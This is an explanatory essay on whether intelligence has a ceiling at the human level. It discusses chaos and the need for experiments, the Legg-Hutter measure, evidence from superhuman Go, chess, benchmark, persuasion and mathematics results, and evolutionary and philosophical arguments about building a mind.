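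Yampolskiy's (2017) reply to Walsh, *The Singularity May Be Near*, observes that a machine doesn't have to solve unsolvable problems to count as superintelligent, because there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. The physical limits may also be too far away to matter. Walsh himself expected machines of superhuman intelligence within 30 or 40 years, and doubted only that their intelligence would grow at a runaway, exponential rate. He saw no reason to think that humans are close to the limits of intelligence, or that the limits must be far above us.

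### Chaos and the need for experiments

Intelligence is also of limited help in predicting chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow exponentially. Suppose that the error in a weather forecast doubles every 1.5 days. After t days, an initial measurement error e₀ has grown to

e₀ × 2^(t/1.5).

Measurements ten times as accurate would add only about five days of useful forecast, because the initial error, though a tenth as large, would grow back to its former size in 1.5 × log₂10 days. Adding 30 days would require measurements about a million times as accurate. A superintelligence might build better instruments and waste less of the data, but reasoning alone could not supply measurements that nobody had made.

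A superintelligence would therefore not be omniscient, and some of its plans would fail for reasons it couldn't have foreseen. However, acting well often doesn't require long forecasts. A sailor who can't predict each gust can still reach port by correcting course as the wind changes. Chaos also limits everyone, so a mind that forecasts a little further than its rivals or recovers faster from surprises would still have an advantage.

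Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the mistaken belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that no mind could learn how human cells age just by reading every existing paper, because the papers don't contain enough data. Someone has to run experiments, and living things take time to grow old. If a ten-year research project consists of three years of thinking and seven of waiting for results, a mind that thought infinitely fast would still need seven years to finish it.

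Hutter reached a similar conclusion from the opposite direction. A mind that speeds up while its surroundings don't has more time to think about each observation but receives fewer observations per hour of thought. The fast mind in the earlier example would have a century to reflect on 53 minutes of news. There may be a limit to how much anyone can learn from so little information.

This is a strong objection to stories in which a superintelligence cures cancer in an afternoon. It is weaker as evidence for a ceiling on intelligence, since greater intelligence reduces the number of experiments needed. A good detective solves a case with clues that everyone else has seen. How much existing scientific data remains unused is an open question, and the answer probably varies by field.

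### A measure of intelligence with a maximum

Even if intelligence has a limit, it could be far above the human level, just as the speed of light is far above the speed of an Olympic sprinter. Kelly argues that intelligence should be finite because temperature, space and speed are, and then asks why humans couldn't already be at the maximum. That argument supports a limit but gives no reason to think humans are near it.

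In *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, James Miles argues that intelligence has a ceiling at the human level because natural selection stops rewarding extra intelligence once a species has enough language and culture to live in very large groups. Ancient DNA evidence of continued change in variants associated with test performance makes it doubtful that selection stops so completely. Even if it does, his ceiling applies only to species that evolve naturally, and engineers can keep improving a machine after natural selection would have stopped.

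Hutter and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed a mathematical measure that makes the question more precise. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, where an environment is anything an agent can interact with, such as a game, a maze or a stock market. Each environment gives the agent rewards, scaled so that the total lies between 0 and 1. The agent's intelligence is then

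Υ = Σ 2^(−K) × V,

where the sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate, V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

The factor 2^(−K) gives simple environments more weight. An environment that needs a 3-bit program has a weight of 1/8, and one that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, though real descriptions would be much longer. This follows Ockham's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. It also avoids the No Free Lunch problem, because the measure does not weight all possible problems equally.

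The score can't exceed 1. Each environment's weight, 2^(−K), is the chance of producing a particular program of K bits by tossing a coin for each bit. The measure uses a programming language in which no complete program is the beginning of another, so a series of tosses can produce at most one program. The weights therefore add up to no more than 1, and no reward is greater than 1. Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, gets the highest score. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Even AIXI scores less than 1, because it has to learn which environment it is in, and some environments punish what others reward. No real computer can run AIXI, but better machines could come closer to its score.

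Nobody knows where humans fall on the scale, and a person's score can't be calculated, because there are infinitely many environments and no program can work out K for all of them. The choice of programming language also changes the weights, so the measure is still partly open to Chilson and Schwitzgebel's complaint that any single scale is arbitrary. Hutter saw no good argument for placing humans near the top. Since people are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, he found it plausible that much more intelligent beings could exist. He doubted that humans are already nearly as good as possible at achieving their goals, but said he could not rule it out.

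Even if humans scored close to the maximum, machines could still overtake them. Suppose there are only three environments, with weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/1,024, and an agent earns rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 in them. It scores about 0.2876. A second agent that earns the same rewards in the first two but a perfect 1 in the third scores about 0.2885. The difference is less than a thousandth, yet if the two agents compete for resources in the third environment, the second gets nearly all of them. Hutter similarly suggested that among agents close to AIXI, a tiny difference in score might decide which of them survived or held power.

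## What machines that outperform people show about the human level

If the human level were a ceiling on intelligence, machines should improve more slowly as they approached it and then stop. Programs have now reached human level at enough tasks to test this prediction.

A machine that does an hour's translation in a second shows only that machines are fast, which is consistent with Deutsch's claim of universality. A machine that beats the best person at a task shows that no individual had reached the limit for that task. If a machine finds something that many people had looked for and missed, humanity as a whole had not reached the limit either. But even a discovery may come from speed alone, if more people with more time would have made it too.

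### Go and chess

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory. DeepMind's program AlphaGo learned first from the moves of human experts, then by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes its training process, which repeats four steps.

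1. A neural network looks at a position and estimates how promising each move is and how likely the player is to win.
2. A search uses these estimates to explore 1,600 continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds, and usually finds a better move than the network would have picked alone.
3. The program plays both sides in this way until one of them wins.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its estimates come closer to the moves the search chose and to the actual winner.

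AlphaGo Zero's network began with random moves. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, then beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master had won all 60 of its games against the strongest professionals.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network without any search | 3,055 |
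| The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| The best human players | No higher than 3,900 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 |

*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* is the source of the human figure. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 3,900 should win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero. This is a rough estimate, because the top programs got their ratings by playing one another. Still, Go programs showed no sign of reaching a ceiling. They had taken over 30 years to cross the human range, then gained more than 1,400 points in the 19 months after the match with Lee.

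AlphaGo Zero's network rates far below the best people without its search, so the program's strength depends partly on examining positions quickly. But speed is not the whole explanation, because older Go programs also searched quickly and played much worse. AlphaGo Zero discovered on its own many of the corner sequences that professionals use, and later chose variations that nobody had known over them. After losing 3–0 to Master in 2017, Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go", according to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*.

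### What people learned from the programs

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after KataGo's preferred move. By this measure, human play hardly improved in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory, then improved sharply.

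Players also became more original. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that led to a sequence not seen in any earlier game, and these moves began to come earlier in the game. Before the programs appeared, original moves scored on average 0.61 points worse than familiar ones on the index of quality. Afterwards the gap was only 0.09 points, even though familiar moves had improved by 0.60 points.

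The players did more than memorise the programs' moves. About 60 per cent of human moves differed from the program's choice, and the quality of those moves rose too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though nearly every game had reached a sequence that nobody had played before by move 21. A before-and-after comparison can't exclude other causes, but *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that makes them less likely. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

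Full-time professionals played at the same level for sixty-six years without reaching the limit of their own brains, let alone the limit of the game, although the plateau would have looked like good evidence of a ceiling. This fits Deutsch's view that ideas are more to blame than brains for lack of progress. But better ideas closed only part of the gap, since no player has passed 3,900 even with superhuman programs to learn from.

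*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested directly whether people can learn what a machine has discovered about chess. AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, taught itself chess without human games. The researchers looked for ideas that AlphaZero used and people did not. They represented each idea as a pattern in the network's internal activity that was stronger in the lines of play AlphaZero chose than in those it rejected. They kept an idea only if a weaker version of the program lacked it and could learn it from examples, which eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then removed ideas that human games could account for just as well as AlphaZero's games.

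Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining ideas. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles based on the same ideas.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined share of correct solutions rose from 25 per cent to 47 per cent. They improved on 8 of the 13 ideas, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. The study had no comparison group and counted a solution as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. The grandmasters may also have simply learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept.

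The study gives universality modest support, since people seem able to learn at least some of what a superhuman program has found. It can't show how much they could learn, because the researchers discarded most of the candidate ideas before any person saw them. Understanding a move after seeing it is also far easier than finding it, so a player who understands an opponent's winning moves only after they are played will still lose.

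### General systems on fixed tests

Board games have simple rules and a clear winner, so success at them may reveal little about general intelligence. Language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, can attempt a much wider range of tasks. One of the strongest is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026.

ARC-AGI-3, the latest of the ARC reasoning tests, puts a player into unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports two sets of results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. They differ in the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what the model can carry from one move to the next.

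| Harness | What the model can carry forward | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes it chooses to keep | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter | Its hidden reasoning, with long histories compressed | 99.9% |

Only the Standard harness is the same for every company's models. News reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The harness can affect a score more than the model does. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even when set to do no extra reasoning, well above its best Standard score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect on Sol.

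Astra also learned the games efficiently, needing fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels in the Provider Adapter harness. That baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level, drawn from about 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize had not selected for skill at puzzles. Astra outperformed a typical player, but nobody has shown that it would beat the best ones. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence, and notes that the games are far more limited than the real world.

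FrontierMath Tier 4 sets a higher standard. It consists of unpublished mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI commissioned from experts. In late 2025, GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of 48, or 13 per cent. OpenAI's own launch announcement for Astra reports a score of 98 per cent. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* states that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions. But on a set of about that size, 98 per cent leaves only one problem unsolved, so access to some of the answers can't explain the whole score.

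Neither test can show how far above people a system is, because scores stop at 100 per cent and two systems of very different ability could both reach that. Every Tier 4 problem also had an author who knew the answer. A perfect score would therefore show that a machine can match many specialists in their own fields, which probably no single mathematician could do, but it wouldn't show that the machine can go beyond what mathematicians collectively know.

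### Persuasion

A contest against experts can measure the size of a machine's lead. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a political policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or AI persuader, and rated their agreement again. The AI systems came from several companies. The table shows how much the human persuaders changed people's opinions on average, compared with a neutral chat on another topic.

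| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. In the first two experiments, none of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the AI's average.

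The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply and answered in less than a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of such claims closely predicted persuasion, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. These AI systems beat the best people available mainly by doing what people do, but faster, which is weak evidence for a higher kind of understanding. They would still have the advantage in an ordinary argument, where nobody would make them slow down.

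The fourth experiment measured behaviour instead of opinions. Participants talked to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. Neither effect was detectable in a new donation decision about four and a half months later. The changes in opinion faded too, though less completely. After five to ten months, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The experiments covered only written conversations between strangers, and face-to-face persuasion might favour people.

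### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics provides the best evidence of discovery by machines, because a computer can check the result. Lean, a programming language for proofs, rejects any step that doesn't follow from accepted rules. A proof that passes is almost certainly valid, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test of unsolved math problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who keeps a list of questions posed by Paul Erdős, chose 68 that were still open in August 2026. Each was important enough that a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each AI model got one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its proof in Lean.

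Astra solved 2 of the 68, and the other four models solved none. It had scored 98 per cent on Tier 4, which suggests that finding an answer nobody knows is much harder. But the Lean requirement also adds to the difficulty. An earlier AI proof about distances between points took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and different settings. Over all its attempts, it solved five problems at least once.

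| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 |

A model that solves a problem once may fail on the next attempt. Epoch AI's attempts cost over $220,000 in total. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's statement that finding solutions to ten open problems cost roughly $2,000. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Epoch AI's includes failures and the writing of Lean proofs. When a company announces successes without saying how many problems it tried, readers have little idea how often its model succeeds.

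By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). That count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, but many came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs.

The AI companies have also announced solutions to some of the most famous problems in mathematics. *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (Hindustan Times), *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times) and *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* (Mint) describe the claims and the checks outsiders had made.

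| Claim | Announced by | Outside checking |
|---|---|---|
| Solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow | OpenAI, 8 September 2026 | A team led from Cambridge found that the Lean code and the written paper do not match, though its leader thinks the code does contain a solution |
| Proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound | OpenAI, 26 October 2026 | Five physicists whom OpenAI convened accepted the Lean proof, but the written proof remained unpublished |
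| Proof of the Kakeya conjecture and disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | OpenAI, 26 October 2026 | OpenAI published the AI's output for experts to examine |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, 20 November 2026 | Two independent groups of Lean experts confirmed the proof the next day |

The Riemann hypothesis says that certain points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on one line. If true, it reveals a great deal about how prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. Alpöge's proof, which he produced with Anthropic's model Claude, runs to about 17 million lines of Lean. Outside experts have confirmed that the proof is correct, but they can't confirm who contributed what. Alpöge says he and Claude worked for about six weeks. He says he steered the research at first but Claude far surpassed him by the end,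 as Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports. Alpöge works for Anthropic and admits that he doesn't yet understand every argument in the proof.

That proof is a discovery, but mathematicians don't yet know whether it contains new kinds of idea. Earlier results may have needed mostly labour. The Yang–Mills proof extends a programme that the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban began in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". He expects the other half of the problem, for which nobody has done similar preparatory work, to take much longer.

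Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, similarly said that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis combines many familiar ideas that people perhaps "hadn't had the courage or the foresight or the mental capacity" to put together. The proof of the full hypothesis seemed completely different to him at first look. If people lacked only courage, speed and persistence could have been enough for machines to overtake them, whereas a lack of mental capacity would be a limit of human minds that machines have now passed.

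Lean verifies that a formal statement follows from the rules, but a person still has to check that the statement means what everyone thinks it means. The experts did this for the Riemann hypothesis. They could do it without following the proof because the statement is much shorter than the proof.

Longer projects are harder to assess. All of Astra's unsuccessful attempts in the Erdős test ran out of money or time, so they don't show whether it would have succeeded with more of either. A fair comparison with people would require paying experts to work on each problem for months. The Riemann proof took weeks, but a mathematician guided the work, so it doesn't show that a model could manage such a project alone.

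### Does training on human text set a ceiling?

The results also bear on an argument that language models cannot get far beyond people. A model learns by predicting what people wrote, and the better it predicts, the more closely it imitates them, including their mistakes. A perfect imitation would be exactly as intelligent as its human sources, so the human level would be a ceiling for language models even if it were not one for intelligence in general.

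Silver and colleagues wrote that data from experts may impose a ceiling on systems that learn to copy it. To test this, they trained a second network, with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, to predict the moves of human players. It predicted those moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train.

A model trained to imitate people can still outperform each of them. Suppose that 101 people answer a yes-or-no question, and each has an independent 60 per cent chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time, so a model that learned to give the most common answer would be more accurate than any of them. A model can also combine knowledge from fields that no single person has time to master. But imitation doesn't correct mistakes that everyone makes. A program that learned only from professional Go games played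 between 1950 and 2016 would have learned the errors that the players shared.

Predicting text can also require more than imitation. The last line of a research paper may report a result that took its authors five years to find. Someone who could reliably predict such lines from the earlier ones would be a better researcher than the authors. Human ability is therefore not the upper limit on how well text can be predicted, though a real model might stop improving long before it could do anything so difficult.

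Reinforcement learning offers a more direct way past the ceiling. The model makes many attempts, something checks which ones succeed, and training makes the successful methods more likely. In Go the rules determine who has won, and in mathematics Lean can check whether a proof is valid. Neither check depends on a person having found the answer first. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of proving a theorem, 500 independent attempts give it a 99 per cent chance of at least one valid proof, which it can then learn from. OpenAI says that Astra's training combined text prediction with reinforcement learning, so Astra's results don't show what a model trained only to predict text could have done.

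The method has two weaknesses. A model with no chance of success on a problem gets no reward to learn from, so it has to start with easier problems or with knowledge copied from people. The method also needs a reliable way to check answers, and no quick test can show whether a constitution will keep the peace for a century or whether a new theory of history is true. For such questions developers have to rely on human judges. People can often recognise good work that they couldn't have produced, so a model might surpass its judges, but only until they could no longer tell which of its answers were better.

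## What evolution and our own existence say about building a mind

Before any computer could prove a hard theorem, the best evidence that someone could build a mind was that nature had already produced one. Moravec compared this with flight, since birds, bats and insects showed that flying was possible long before people managed it. Engineers can plan ahead, which evolution cannot, so they should be able to match its results. This reasoning supports claims 3 and 4 only up to the human level, because evolution has produced nothing above it.

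### Two versions of the argument

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two versions. Both assume that human intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve.

The first is the argument from problem difficulty. If a blind search found a design for intelligence, such designs can't be very rare or hard to find, so engineers should be able to find one too, by whatever method they choose. This version also needs a premise about how good engineers are at solving such problems, which evolution can't establish. Anyone confident enough in engineers wouldn't need the evolutionary argument.

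The second argument relies on evolutionary algorithms, programs that make many variants of a design, test them, keep the best and alter those again. With enough computing power, programmers could use them to repeat evolution without understanding intelligence.

Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much power that would take. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. With 100,000 neurons each, as in a fruit fly, they have 10²⁴ neurons between them, and a generous allowance for all other animals raises the total to 10²⁵. Nervous systems are less than a billion years old, so a computer that repeated their history in one year would have to run a billion times faster than life. The number of operations it must perform each second is therefore

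10²⁵ × 10⁹ × c,

where c is the number of operations needed to simulate one neuron for one second.

| Model of a neuron | Operations per neuron per second (c) | Operations per second in total |
|---|---|---|
| Highly abstract | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ |
| Very simple | 1,000 | 10³⁷ |
| Electrically realistic | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ |
| Realistic, with many compartments | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ |

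The published range is 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, although these inputs don't explain its lower end. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10¹⁶. Computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years, and a century of progress at that rate would only just reach 10³¹.

Programmers could avoid much of evolution's waste. Much of natural selection's power goes into things like the contest between parasites and immune systems, and evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been fatal. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether avoiding such waste would make the task 10⁵ or 10²⁵ times easier. But the estimate leaves out the simulated world the creatures would live in.

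AI developers ended up using a different method. They train a neural network by calculating how a small change to each connection would affect its errors, then adjust all the connections together, whereas evolution depends only on which animals leave more descendants. Language models also start from human writing, so their developers are copying what human minds produced instead of repeating the search that led to those minds. The estimate therefore applies to a method that nobody has needed to use.

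### Why our existence proves less than it seems

Both versions assume that evolving human intelligence was not extremely hard. It seems obvious that our existence supports this, but it may not.

In a universe where a trillion planets have life, intelligence might be easy to evolve and arise on one in ten of them. Then 100 billion planets would have inhabitants who could ask how hard it was. If intelligence were hard to evolve and arose on only one in a billion, 1,000 planets would have such inhabitants, but they too would find that evolution had succeeded on their planet, and nobody would be on the other planets to notice that it had failed. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because we can only observe histories in which observers like us came to exist.

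Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first. Intelligent beings are certain to find that intelligence evolved on their planet, whether it evolves easily or rarely, so the discovery doesn't change the odds of either hypothesis. The same would be true if intelligence arose on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, an extreme case that Shulman and Bostrom consider.

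Philosophers disagree about this reasoning, and a thought experiment shows why. Suppose someone tosses a coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or 1,000 if it lands tails. You wake in one of the rooms and learn that its number is between 1 and 10.

- The Self-Sampling Assumption tells you to reason as if you were a random member of the group of all observers like you. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only one person in a hundred is after tails, so heads is now 100 times as likely as tails.
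- The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence is itself evidence for there being many observers. Tails was therefore 100 times as likely before you learned your room number, and learning it makes the odds even.

On the second view, our existence is strong evidence that intelligence evolves easily. In the example of the trillion planets, our existence favours the easy case by 100 million to one, because that case has 100 million times as many inhabited planets. But Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues point out in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021) that this view makes almost any bizarre theory believable if the theory includes enough observers, such as a theory that every planet has countless copies on "other planes". Because the view can outweigh nearly any amount of biological evidence, it is a poor basis for confidence about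 AI.

Daniel Whitmire denies that the selection effect applies to the origin of life. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) reports his argument that before life began, Earth was no different from any other lifeless planet of its kind, so what happened here is as informative as what happens on a typical planet. That would be right if someone had picked Earth at random before life began and then watched it. But we study Earth because we live on it, and we could not have lived on a planet where life never began.

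### Octopuses, crows and dolphins

The selection effect guarantees intelligence only in our own line of descent, so clever animals that are distantly related to us are better evidence of how easily intelligence evolves. Chimpanzees are weak evidence, because close relatives of an intelligent species are likely to be intelligent too.

| Animal | Last ancestor shared with humans | Examples of ability |
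|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | A small mammal in the age of the dinosaurs | Complex social behaviour |
| Elephants | About 100 million years ago | Tool use, a sense of number |
| Crows and ravens | 300 to 324 million years ago | Making tools, planning ahead |
| Octopuses and cuttlefish | More than 550 million years ago | Tool use, memory for where and how they learned something |

The ancestor we share with octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature with a very simple nervous system. *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us*, an essay on an online forum, argues that the step from that creature to the octopus can't have been extremely hard, because it happened outside our own lineage. The ancestor we share with dolphins was probably less intelligent than an octopus, and its descendants reached the level of dolphins outside our lineage too. The essay concludes that it is fairly easy for evolution to get from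 the simplest brains to a dolphin's. This argument treats intelligence as roughly a single scale, which is open to dispute.

Clever brains seem to have evolved in at least two ways, and studies of brain cells make their separate origins more convincing. The research institute Ikerbasque reports that birds kept most of the inhibitory neurons found in other vertebrates, but most of their excitatory neurons, which pass information on, evolved in new ways. According to *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, crows and parrots match great apes on many tests with brains of 1 to 25 grams, compared with about 400 grams for a chimpanzee.

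However, these animals may have shared some of our luck. Eyes evolved separately in many lineages, but they all use light-sensitive proteins inherited from a common ancestor. Perhaps the worm-like ancestor also had an inconspicuous feature that made its nervous system unusually easy to improve. If mammals and birds became clever only because an asteroid wiped out most of the dinosaurs, they owe their success to the same accident.

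No other lineage has produced anything like human technology. In slides on the same problem, Shulman lists the remaining possibilities: human-level intelligence may evolve easily from simple brains, the last step from the level of a crow or chimpanzee may be very hard, or the original nervous system may have been a lucky one. The lack of a second technological species doesn't show that the last step is hard, because the first such species may prevent others from evolving. Humans have already driven many large animals to extinction.

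### The timing of the great transitions

All animals exist because of a few earlier events, such as the origin of life and of complex cells, that may have happened only once. The main clue about these events is when they happened.

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that the time intelligent life took to evolve on Earth is similar to the planet's habitable lifetime. On current estimates, it took about 4 billion years, and the brightening Sun will end complex life in roughly another billion. Evolution and the ageing of stars are separate processes, so the two periods could have differed by any factor. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than this, we should probably have appeared on a much younger Earth. Carter thought it more likely that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable. In that case, most planets never produce it, and the few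 that do tend to produce it late.

He proposed that evolution had to pass through a number of hard steps, each of which would on average take longer than the planet's habitable lifetime. The economist Robin Hanson used locks to explain the consequences. Suppose many people each have one hour to open five locks by guessing, and the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Among the few who succeed, each of the last three locks takes roughly a quarter of an hour, even though the last is 100 times as hard as the third. A lock that took a million years on average would also take these few people about a quarter of an hour.

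The timing of a success can therefore suggest how many hard steps there were, but not how hard they were. With n hard steps, the chance of finishing by time t is proportional to tⁿ. If a planet is habitable for 5.5 billion years, the share of its possible successes that come at least 1.1 billion years before the end is

(4.4 / 5.5)ⁿ.

This probability is 21 per cent for seven steps and about one in five billion for a hundred, so our history can't have contained nearly that many. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step has occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. This is encouraging for AI engineers, but even one step could be hard enough to make intelligence extremely rare.

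Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead fixed the number of steps and estimated how long each would take on average. To reflect uncertainty about even the order of magnitude, they started by giving every power of ten between about 10⁻¹⁴ and 10¹⁰ billion years the same probability. They then updated these probabilities using the fossil dates, allowing for the selection effect. The table gives the probability, on their model, that Earth had more than a 1 per cent chance of producing intelligent life in time.

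| Transitions included | Before the fossil dates | After the fossil dates |
|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% | 2.6% |
| Life, complex cells, intelligence | 27% | 0.22% |
| Life, complex cells, sex, intelligence | 18% | 0.03% |

The result depends heavily on the range of transition times assumed at the start. The dates rule out very fast transitions but fit slow and extremely slow ones equally well, so much of the final probability falls on the longest times in that range. Assuming a much shorter maximum would avoid the pessimistic result, but with three transitions, that maximum would have to be as short as about 40 billion years to give even a 10 per cent probability that Earth's chance was better than one in ten.

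*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) proposes that there were no hard steps, and that humans appeared late because Earth could not support them earlier, for example because the air had too little oxygen. Some transitions may look unique only because rivals that also made them died out. The paper gives the example of *Paulinella*, an amoeba that acquired light-harvesting parts from bacteria about 100 million years ago, much as the ancestors of plants had done some 900 million or more years before. Only three such species are known. If they had lived and died out in the distant past, nobody would know that the step had happened twice.

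Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted Carter. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried a version in which the last two transitions had to wait for oxygen and animals on land, and it still put over 60 per cent of the probability on chances below one in a trillion. But that figure again depends on the starting range, so biologists will probably need to learn how each transition happened to settle the matter.

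Much of this dispute doesn't matter for AI, because a programmer doesn't have to create life, complex cells or sexual reproduction. Even if intelligent beings are extremely rare in the universe, those that exist could find intelligent machines easy to build. Evolution would give engineers reason to worry only if intelligent brains were unlikely to evolve from simpler ones. The intelligence of octopuses and crows, which evolved separately from ours, makes that less likely.

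### Can a computer have a mind at all?

Some philosophers and scientists argue that computers can't have minds, no matter how easily brains evolved. Their arguments address different questions, and only some give reason to doubt that machines could succeed humans.

The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that a person is not a computer. He relied on a theorem, published by Kurt Gödel in 1931, that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. A computer follows such rules, Lucas argued, but a person can see that the statement its rules cannot prove is true. Roger Penrose later developed the argument and suggested that the brain uses physical processes that no computer can imitate.

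The weak point in Lucas's argument is the assumption of consistency. A person can see that the Gödel statement is true only by knowing that the rules never lead to a contradiction, and nobody could know this about a program as complicated as a brain. People also have blind spots of the same kind. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas can't say so without contradicting himself. AI systems have settled several of the problems that Erdős left open, despite Gödel's limit.

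Searle imagines someone who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering questions written in Chinese by following instructions in English. To people outside, the room seems to understand Chinese, but the person inside understands none of it. Searle concludes that a computer can't understand anything merely by running a program. The usual reply is that the whole system understands, just as a brain does even though no single neuron in it does. Searle also accepts that the brain is a kind of machine, so his argument doesn't rule out a conscious machine built differently from a digital computer.

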